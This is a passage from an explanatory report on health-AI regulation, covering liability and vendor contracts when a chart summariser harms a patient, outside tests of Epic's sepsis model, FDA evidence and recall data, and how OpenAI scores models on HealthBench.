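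The commission's main proposals on authorisation and monitoring are for medical devices, and six weeks earlier the MHRA had confirmed that a tool for drafting discharge summaries isn't one. The commission suggested updating the definition of a device, and it criticised self-declared class I registration for revealing too little about risks and benefits. Unless the government changes the definition, the learner-driver stage will not cover the generative tools that hospitals have adopted fastest.

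*Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, is non-binding advice to the government, which has promised a separate response. Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, the charity that did the commission's research. She said at the launch that the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to put AI into use and monitor it safely at the scale now needed.

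## Liability and contracts when a tool harms a patient

Regulators in the US and Europe let hospitals use most chart summarisers without requiring anyone to test them. But if a patient is hurt, a court may have to decide who should have tested the tool. Suppose the woman with the ulcer goes home with instructions to resume her usual medicines, takes her blood thinner that evening and bleeds again four days later. She survives after a week in intensive care and calls a lawyer.

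In the United States, the patient could bring a malpractice claim against the physician who signed the instructions, a negligence claim against the hospital, and a defective-product claim against the vendor or the model developer. She can bring several claims at once. These claims fall mostly under state law, so the details vary by state.

### What she would have to prove

The malpractice claim is the easiest to start. The patient must show that the physician fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and that this caused her injury. The gastroenterologist's note was in the chart, and a competent doctor would have read it before restarting a blood thinner in someone who had just bled. Arguing that software wrote the sentence doesn't help the physician much, because the physician signed it.

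Malpractice law also encourages doctors to stick to ordinary practice. Doing so usually protects them from liability, even if an AI tool recommended something better, but departing from it on a tool's advice usually exposes them to liability if the patient is harmed. This could change if AI becomes part of the standard of care, which Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests may happen. In a brief on state policy, the American Medical Association already asks what liability physicians face for not using AI.

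A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. But many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors. To hold the hospital liable for a contractor's negligence, the patient generally has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. The patient could also sue over the hospital's own conduct. Courts have long expected hospitals to check surgeons' competence before letting them operate, and a lawyer could argue that a hospital owes similar care when it picks an AI summariser. It would be harder to argue that the hospital should have supervised every draft, since courts rarely expect managers to watch treatment decisions as they happen.

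*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996) may be the most useful precedent. The New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective jaw implant that a surgeon had chosen, but left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implant. The court thought such a duty would be unwise if it were expensive and merely duplicated the FDA's work with fewer patients to learn from. The FDA has usually done no such work on chart summarisers, but a community hospital testing one would still have few patients to learn from.

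Whether a hospital was negligent also depends on what hospitals ordinarily do. If hospitals don't ordinarily test their summarisers, one that never tested its own can argue that it followed normal practice. Courts can still find a whole industry careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not carrying radios, even though most tugs lacked them. Courts defer more to custom in medicine, but voluntary guidance on testing could gradually change what counts as ordinary practice.

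Strict product liability doesn't require her to prove carelessness. She must show that the product had a defect, for example in its design or warnings, and that the defect caused her injury. If the vendor's software skipped gastroenterologists' notes, that looks like a design defect. But most courts have been reluctant to treat health care software as a product at all, reasoning that it gives advice and a doctor decides. This may be shifting outside medicine. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a plaintiff proceed with a claim that a companion chatbot app was a defective product.

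An injured patient would find it harder to hold the model developer liable than the vendor. A company that supplies a sound component generally isn't liable just because someone else built a dangerous product with it, so the patient would have to trace the error to the model itself.

A vendor that keeps its summariser outside device law, and never takes it to the FDA, gives up one defence against lawsuits. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's most demanding approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety, though it had held in 1996 that the easier 510(k) route gives little such protection.

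### Proving what the tool did

Ulcers can bleed again on their own. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of patients like her bleed again within two weeks without the drug and 8% with it. Of every eight who bleed while taking it, five would have bled anyway, so the chance that the drug caused her bleed is three in eight, or about 38%. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50%, so she could lose on this point even though the instruction was plainly wrong. If the drug raised the risk to 12%, the chance would be seven in twelve, or about 58%, and she could win. Some states also compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome, which would help her.

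She must then connect the instruction to the tool, and the tool's error to the right company. Her lawyer would want the original draft, the physician's edits, the notes the software selected, and the hospital's prompt and the model version in use that day. Two years later, some of these may no longer exist. Running the tool again would prove little, since its output varies and the developer may have retired that version. The vendor and the developer may also resist handing over prompts and test results, claiming they are trade secrets.

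In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello, who teaches law and medicine at Stanford, predicts that a poor model nobody can understand may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to explain. Lawyers will struggle to prove that the poor model caused the harm. Keeping a person in the loop may also make hospitals and clinicians more likely to be liable, since a lawyer can connect the error to how that person used the tool. If Mello is right, fear of lawsuits could push buyers toward opaque tools, which are harder to test.

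Courts have decided very few cases that could confirm any of this. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That tool wasn't a general model, but the vendor of a discharge summariser would surely make the same argument.

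Dinerstein's *When A.I. Fails Patients, Who's Accountable?* summarises a review of case law in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that found only a "somewhat faint" signal. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics' *An unstable situation* (2026) that courts are used to claims against doctors and hospitals but have hardly any earlier rulings to follow when an AI tool is to blame. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, is more confident. He told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do, but he was speaking about AI in general, where there have been more lawsuits.

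The shortage of cases is poor evidence that the tools are safe. Hospitals only began using generative tools in 2023, malpractice claims often take years, and most settle without a judgment. Some injured patients will never learn that text written by a model led to their injury.

### How contracts move the loss

The woman never signed the vendor's contract, so it can't take away her right to sue. It does help decide who finally pays. These are the clauses that matter most:

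| Clause | What it may provide | Effect in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Clinicians must check every output and make all medical decisions | The vendor blames the physician who missed the error |
| Liability cap | The vendor owes the hospital no more than, say, a year's fees | The hospital recovers little, even if the vendor was at fault |
| Indemnity | One party promises to cover the other's losses | The hospital may have to repay what the vendor pays her |
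| Usage terms | The developer forbids or restricts medical uses of its model | The developer says that the vendor or hospital broke the rules |
| Testing data | The vendor shares its results and lets the hospital audit the tool | The hospital can look for the fault beforehand, and prove it afterwards |
| Notice of updates | The vendor warns the hospital before changing the model | The hospital can rerun its blood-thinner cases first |

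Suppose a jury awards the patient $1.5 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor, whose software skipped the crucial note, and 40% to the hospital and its employed physician. If each pays its share, the vendor owes $900,000 and the hospital $600,000. But if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor against patients' claims, it must reimburse the vendor's $900,000 and so bears the full $1.5 million, even though the jury found the vendor mostly at fault. The hospital's malpractice insurance may not cover the extra $900,000, because many policies exclude liabilities assumed by contract.

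If she sues only the hospital, the liability cap has a similar effect. The hospital pays the whole award and then tries to recover the vendor's share, but with a cap of 200,000 dollars, it still bears at least 1.3 million dollars of the award. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses, particularly in cases of gross negligence, but a hospital would be unwise to count on that.

The general model's terms of use can also affect liability. OpenAI's usage policy, as revised in October 2025, barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A physician who reads and signs the discharge instructions probably satisfies such a term. If the hospital sends its weekend drafts straight to patients, it probably breaches the term and gives the developer a defence. Like US device law, these terms rely on a clinician's review that nobody is required to test.

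Mello advised hospitals in 2024 to bargain over contract terms while many vendors were eager to sell, often in exchange for patient data. Hospitals should make developers carry a fair share of the liability, negotiate over disclaimers that shift it to users, and record exactly which model version they are running. This is good advice for a large health system choosing among start-ups, but a community hospital whose summariser comes with its record system can't easily threaten to buy another one.

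Some vendors accept liability for their tools. Digital Diagnostics, which makes a tool that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, has carried malpractice insurance for it and assumed liability for injuries it causes. By doing so, the company also shows buyers that it believes its own test results. Vendors can accept liability much more easily for a tool that answers one question, because an insurer can set a premium based on a known error rate. Nobody can yet state a single error rate for a general model that works from prompts written by 300 hospitals.

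Testing and notice clauses can also work against the hospital. If the vendor changes the model without the 30 days' warning it promised, the hospital has a good claim for breach of contract. But if the hospital received the warning and did nothing, the patient's lawyer will question its failure to act.

### The American Medical Association's framework

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA, the largest US physicians' group, published a framework for clinical AI liability on October 29, 2026. The framework gives physicians, AI developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. Its central argument, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), is that physicians shouldn't have to stand between an AI tool and patient harm when they don't control much of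 the tool's development and deployment.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses matter in the 1.5 million dollar example because they could make the hospital repay the vendor, the only party that could have corrected the note selection for every customer.

Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the group also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular tool, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

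Much of this follows from an older AMA principle, quoted in Nashville Medical News, that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and to avert harm through "design, development, validation, and implementation". That principle supports making vendors pay for errors in note selection and hospitals pay for errors in their own prompts. It also protects physicians less than the AMA might like, because the physician who signs the discharge instructions is sometimes best placed to catch an error in them.

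The AMA represents physicians, and others assign liability differently. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA complained to Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors, would make the physician solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the federation's emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

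Many cases under the AMA's proposed shield would depend on the meaning of "as intended". Vendors intend physicians to check the draft, so a physician who signs without reading it would presumably lose the protection, while one who reads it quickly and misses the error might keep it. A rule on mandates would raise similar arguments. If the hospital calls the summariser optional but schedules discharges on the assumption that everyone uses it, a lawyer could argue either way about whether its use was required.

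Compulsory insurance might encourage testing more than the shield would. An insurer has to set a premium, so it has a reason to ask for error rates and to charge more when a vendor can't provide them. However, so few claims have been decided that insurers have little experience on which to base premiums, and some might refuse to cover general models or exclude the riskiest uses.

### Europe's new product liability rules

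European patients should soon have an easier claim against the vendor. The EU's revised product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It also covers tools that the EU's testing rules leave out, because the summariser doesn't have to be a medical device or a high-risk system.

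The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose its own, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or the causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

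A vendor can't contract out of its liability to the patient. She can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the general model, if the vendor built it into the product. A manufacturer usually has a defence if the defect didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if a software update under its control caused the defect. The vendor would therefore be responsible for the model that dropped the warning in the fifth month.

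Vendors might argue that a wrong sentence about a blood thinner is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. They could cite a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The better view is probably that the software that wrote the sentence is the defective product, but no court has settled this for a chart summariser.

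A hospital that only uses the tool isn't its manufacturer, so claims against hospitals and doctors will mostly stay under each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Companies and hospitals can still use indemnity clauses to divide the cost among themselves after the patient has been paid.

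When patients benefit depends on national parliaments. If a member state transposes the directive late, a patient there can't rely on it directly against a private vendor, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The old rules also still apply to products already on the market, unless the vendor later modifies those products substantially.

### Whether fear of lawsuits leads to testing

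In theory, if these companies and hospitals expect to pay for injuries, they will test without being ordered to whenever a test costs less than the payouts it prevents. Their incentive to test therefore depends on how much of the harm they have to pay for. For a hospital, that may be very little, judging from an example with invented numbers.

Suppose the hospital discharges 600 patients on blood thinners a year and the tool gets one draft in 50 wrong. Physicians correct nine of the 12 wrong drafts, and three patients go home with bad instructions. If one in ten of those patients is seriously injured, the hospital can expect 0.3 serious injuries a year. At $1 million in harm per injury, the expected harm is $300,000 a year. But if only one seriously injured patient in ten sues and wins, the hospital's expected bill is $30,000. Avoiding that bill would just cover the $30,000 local check in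 the earlier cost example, and only if the check prevented every injury. It would cover less than a tenth of the full $330,000 test.

For a vendor with 300 such hospitals as customers, the expected bill for the same fault is 9 million dollars a year if the vendor is liable. That is 30 times the 300,000 dollars that the common part of the testing costs, so the vendor would test. An indemnity clause instead leaves each hospital with an expected bill of 30,000 dollars a year, and then nobody has a strong financial reason to run the common tests. Keeping liability with the vendor could therefore lead to a good deal of testing, so the AMA's complaint about these clauses bears on safety as well as money.

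Even then, lawsuits would be a poor guide to what to test. They come years after the fault, they depend on which patients find lawyers, and a settlement may keep the details from other hospitals. They also do nothing about harms too small to sue over, such as two days spent trying to reach a clinic.

Testing can also make a hospital's legal position worse. Suppose its pharmacists review 150 drafts in March and find three with the wrong blood-thinner instruction. They report this to a committee, which asks the vendor for a fix but leaves the tool on. In June the woman bleeds. If her lawyer obtains the report, the lawyer can show that the hospital knew about the danger, which makes negligence easier to prove and might support punitive damages. A hospital that had never tested the tool could argue that it didn't know about the errors and that neighbouring hospitals didn't test either.

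Hospital lawyers can draw on some legal protections. Many states protect the records of committees that review the quality of care, and a 2005 federal law protects certain safety information that hospitals send to registered patient safety organisations. The protection doesn't cover the patient's chart, and it may not cover a test that the hospital ran to decide whether to buy the tool or to meet a contract term. The rule against using later repairs as proof of negligence doesn't help, because it covers steps taken after the injury and the March review came before it.

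Ignorance isn't a complete defence, because a hospital can be liable for a danger it should have known about. A jury may be harsh on a hospital that gave a tool to every ward and never read a sample of its drafts. A hospital that found the errors in March and switched off the blood-thinner section the same week would probably have avoided the injury. The legal danger comes mainly from finding a fault and continuing to use the tool, which is tempting for a hospital that can't repair it and has no staff to write the instructions by hand.

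Strict product liability gives vendors less reason to avoid looking for defects, because a patient doesn't have to show what the vendor knew. Under the EU directive, a vendor can sometimes escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so the vendor gains nothing by not looking. American hospitals don't have the same incentive to look, because patients sue them for negligence.

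## What outside testing and recalls revealed about earlier clinical AI

Outside researchers have tested some of the simpler AI tools that hospitals used for years before general models arrived. These tests are useful because courts have decided too few cases to show how well hospital AI works. The best-known of the tested tools is a model that Epic built to predict sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

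Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives, so even a few hours' warning would be valuable. In 2018 Epic released a model within its record system that gave each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

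Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model was a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that weighs facts from the chart. One of those facts, whether a clinician had ordered antibiotics, later proved very important.

Epic's information sheet reported a discrimination score of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This score is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

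Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospitals use Epic, tested the company's sepsis model on their own patients and published the results in June 2021. They compared its scores with patient outcomes across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults. They counted 2,552 stays as sepsis cases because they either met the federal government's surveillance criteria or had a sepsis diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of one another. After excluding scores that came too late to help, the researchers calculated a discrimination score of 0.63. This means that when a stay with sepsis was paired with one without, the model scored the sepsis stay higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

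With the alert threshold set at 6, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%, and missed 1,709. The score of 0.63 is a different measure and doesn't mean that the model caught 63% of cases. The model also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

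Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two scores in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. But a hospital that saw only the score on the information sheet would not have known how much it depended on the definition.

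Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases, and probably more. Changing the threshold can't improve the 0.63, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

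Epic had a better argument about the model's purpose, which was to find patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss. It pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 such patients in the Michigan data. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis but hadn't received timely antibiotics, and earlier treatment might have helped some of them. But clinicians would have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find each one. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed got timely antibiotics. That leaves roughly 680 patients whom the model didn't flag and clinicians didn't treat in time.

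A second Michigan team tested whether the model gave clinicians any information they didn't already have. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) analysed 77,582 hospital stays, some from the same period as the first study. The model scored 0.87 when the team counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The score fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

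According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspected that the health data partly reflected clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis. That may not explain the whole drop, because records also hold less information early in a stay, which would make any model less accurate. Still, a vendor could honestly have reported 0.87 for a model that gave almost no early warning.

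Performance also varied by hospital. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would do well at another with sicker patients.

### The revised model

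Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan paper came out, and released it in 2022. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that the company had adopted Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis. The new version can also be adjusted to each hospital's past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's updated sepsis model at four US health systems on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays. The discrimination score ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time the vendor's results transferred fairly well. The new version also did well on the test that the old one had failed.

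| Who tested | Version | Predictions counted | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | Up to the time a clinician stepped in | 0.76–0.83 |
| First Michigan team | 1 | Early enough to help | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.65–0.84 |
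| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82–0.92 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80–0.90 |

Even though the model distinguished well between patients with and without sepsis, hospitals still needed to test it locally. Catching 60% of the cases in the analysis required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients, and it could have learned how many only by testing the model on its own records. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University.

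Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model gave warning of. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. Those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are included, the model gave warning of only about 42% of cases.

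The four health systems were already showing the alerts to clinicians, which may have inflated the results. An alert can prompt a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis. They found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is some reassurance. The study didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original, four years after outsiders had published evidence against it.

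### Evidence behind devices the FDA authorised

FDA authorisation doesn't guarantee that a hospital can find better evidence. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the public documents for 903 AI devices on the agency's list up to August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there was none for 218 (24.1%), and did not state either way for the other 180. They identified only 12 of the 505 studies as randomised trials. More than half of the summaries that mentioned a study didn't give its design.

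The studies were often small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found a median sample size of 300 among those with a reported figure. If 30 of 300 patients have the condition and the device finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. A hospital could not tell from such a study whether the device would miss about 3% of patients with the condition or about 26%.

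Only three of the 691 summaries reported patient outcomes, such as survival. Most reported measures like accuracy, if they gave any results. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a tool helps patients, because an accurate alert has no benefit if nobody acts on it.

Companies may give the FDA evidence that doesn't appear in these summaries, so a study missing from the public record may still have been done. That matters when judging the FDA's reviewers, but hospitals can't use evidence that isn't public. Most of the devices also went through the 510(k) pathway, which doesn't always require new clinical testing.

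### What recalls can and can't show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not devices, and about 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

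The same researchers found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Later work makes it less clear how strongly this supports testing before sale. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices. Companies recalled 43 of them, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one.

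Much of that difference may have other causes. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, perhaps because they have more parts that can break. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated the first-year recall risk for one typical kind of device at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates were uncertain enough that there might be no difference.

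The recall studies also overlap heavily. Both draw on the FDA's list of AI devices, and the 903 devices and 43 recalls are the same ones Windecker and colleagues had already described. Agreement among the three studies is therefore weaker support than if each had examined a separate group of devices.

Many recalls have little to do with AI. The examples Lin and colleagues collected include a battery that ran down too fast, a probe handle that might crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Software problems caused 85 of the 113 recalls in their sample, but some of those recalls were for machines that wouldn't start up on time.

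A low recall rate is also poor evidence of safety. A vendor can fix a fault through an ordinary update instead of a recall, and it can't recall a product for a fault nobody has noticed. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices in the analysis by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Alternatively, their products may have more users, who have more chances to find faults.

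### Why the FDA's database misses AI failures

After a device goes on sale, the FDA depends largely on others to report faults. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if it must act urgently to prevent substantial harm to the public. The reports go into a database called MAUDE, where they are classed as malfunction, injury or death, the three categories that the hospital association criticised.

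In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Nearly two-thirds concerned just two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar. Those products weren't necessarily worse than the rest, since their makers may have been more diligent about reporting. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database of reports, because it doesn't record how often people use each device.

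The reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two were labeled "death", but neither death appeared related to the device, according to the families' accounts. Labels can also understate danger. A remote heart monitor had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

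The main problem, which better form-filling would not solve, is that some AI failures are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The estimate could be reasonable for any one healthy patient, since it leaves a 20% chance of no disease. The error becomes obvious only when someone compares all 100 estimates with the results.

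The sepsis model failed in much this way. Each of the 1,709 missed cases could have looked like a hard diagnosis, and each false alarm like reasonable caution. The Michigan researchers saw the pattern because they analysed tens of thousands of hospital stays together. Clinicians may also ignore a tool they find unhelpful, and then nobody has a reason to file a report.

Suppose the discharge tool in the running example were a medical device. A physician who noticed the wrong blood-thinner instruction would probably correct it without reporting it. If the woman with the ulcer bled at home, the hospital might report an injury, but only if someone connected the bleed with the draft. Even then, the FDA couldn't learn from the category "injury" that the vendor had changed the model in the fifth month.

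The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to add fields for mismatches between training data and patients, and for algorithmic stability, meaning that similar patients get similar outputs. These fields would make AI problems easier to search for, but they could only describe problems that someone had already found. Device classifications currently have no codes specific to AI, so researchers have to screen reports partly by hand, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

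Babic and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, in which manufacturers would report every three months on significant changes to training data or to the conditions in which people use the device, and would check whether similar patients were getting different answers. This has a better chance of finding hidden faults because manufacturers would have to look for them. They would also need information from hospitals, since they may not know that the patients have changed. Neither proposal would cover a chart summariser that doesn't count as a medical device.

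### Why general models may be harder to check

The sepsis model shows that a vendor's test results may not hold at another hospital, and that outsiders can discover this. It doesn't show how often such failures occur, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to tools that fail. The model's second version is a useful counterexample.

The sepsis model was also unusually easy to test. It produced a score for every patient, and the hospital's records later showed, at least roughly, who had developed sepsis. The second Michigan team could use scores the hospital's system had already calculated, and a computer could do most of the comparison. A community hospital might lack the staff for this, but its records would contain the outcomes needed for the test.

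Records don't contain a correct discharge summary to compare with each draft. Someone has to decide what the draft should have included, and two good physicians may disagree. At ten minutes per draft, a physician would need about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to check one draft for each stay in the first Michigan study. A hospital could learn a lot from a much smaller sample, but it would probably miss rare errors.

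Some errors in a general model's text may be easier to recognise individually than errors in a risk score, though measuring how often they happen takes more work. A physician who knows the patient can see when "resume your usual medicines" is wrong, but can't tell by looking at a sepsis score of 14 whether it should have been 30.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) argues that general models need testing on the particular task and in the hospital where people will use them. It acknowledges that the hospitals least able to pay for this often serve the patients most at risk. It calls on vendors to supply ready-made tools for local testing, and it questions whether a hospital without the means to evaluate an AI system safely should have it at all. This is an opinion paper, but the variation among hospitals in the sepsis studies supports its case for local testing.

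Outside validation is also slow. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, and the four-system study appeared in February 2026. A vendor that changed its general model four times a year would have released about a dozen versions in that time, and the published results might describe a version that no hospital still used.

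## Experiments on general models: what tests before sale show and miss

Testing a general model can be much quicker than following patients through a hospital. A developer can put thousands of health questions to a new model and have another model mark the answers before any hospital has access. These tests are inexpensive to repeat after every update, but most cover only the model itself.

### How OpenAI scores its models on health

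OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model being tested must answer. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to write the marking criteria. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. A language model checks which criteria each answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

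Suppose a daughter asks about restarting her mother's blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. The physicians might award 7 points for telling her to call the doctor before changing anything, 7 for listing signs of another bleed and 6 for asking which drug it is. They might deduct 9 for saying most people can restart it as soon as they get home. An answer that does all four things scores 11 out of 20, or 55%. An answer that only tells her to call the doctor scores 35%, although it is safer. A hospital can't tell from an average over thousands of conversations how many answers gave unsafe advice but still scored well.

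OpenAI has since added several variants. HealthBench Hard contains difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on. HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians in 27 specialties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, gives these scores out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
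|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

The scores are adjusted for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On the Professional test, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

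Answers lose points for anything useful they leave out, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 42% of them were wrong. In 2025 OpenAI reported that HealthBench scores had doubled between its earlier models GPT-4o and o3. Progress on the original test is now slow, and OpenAI thinks the test is close to the point where differences between models are mostly noise. The company recommends the Professional version because it says gains on that version have better predicted gains on its private tests, but outsiders can't check this claim.

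OpenAI designed the test, chose the physicians, ran the test on its own models and published the results. Nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it revised the scores because it had set up the test wrongly. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products, had already listed the Professional score as 63.4. The correction was small and in OpenAI's favour, but few hospitals would have noticed a larger one.

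Comparing suppliers is harder still. OpenAI's scoring isn't comparable with the scoring in Anthropic's system cards, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results. Vellum listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and the newer Fable 5.1 at 56.6, but a hospital can't use these figures to choose between the two companies or to conclude that the update made the model worse.

Even a model's name may not identify which version or settings the developer tested. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, it kept the July versions in two of its own products. It ran the safety tests for the August versions at the lowest reasoning settings, to match how most people use them. A vendor that uses a higher setting is selling something slightly different from what OpenAI tested.

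### Tests by outsiders

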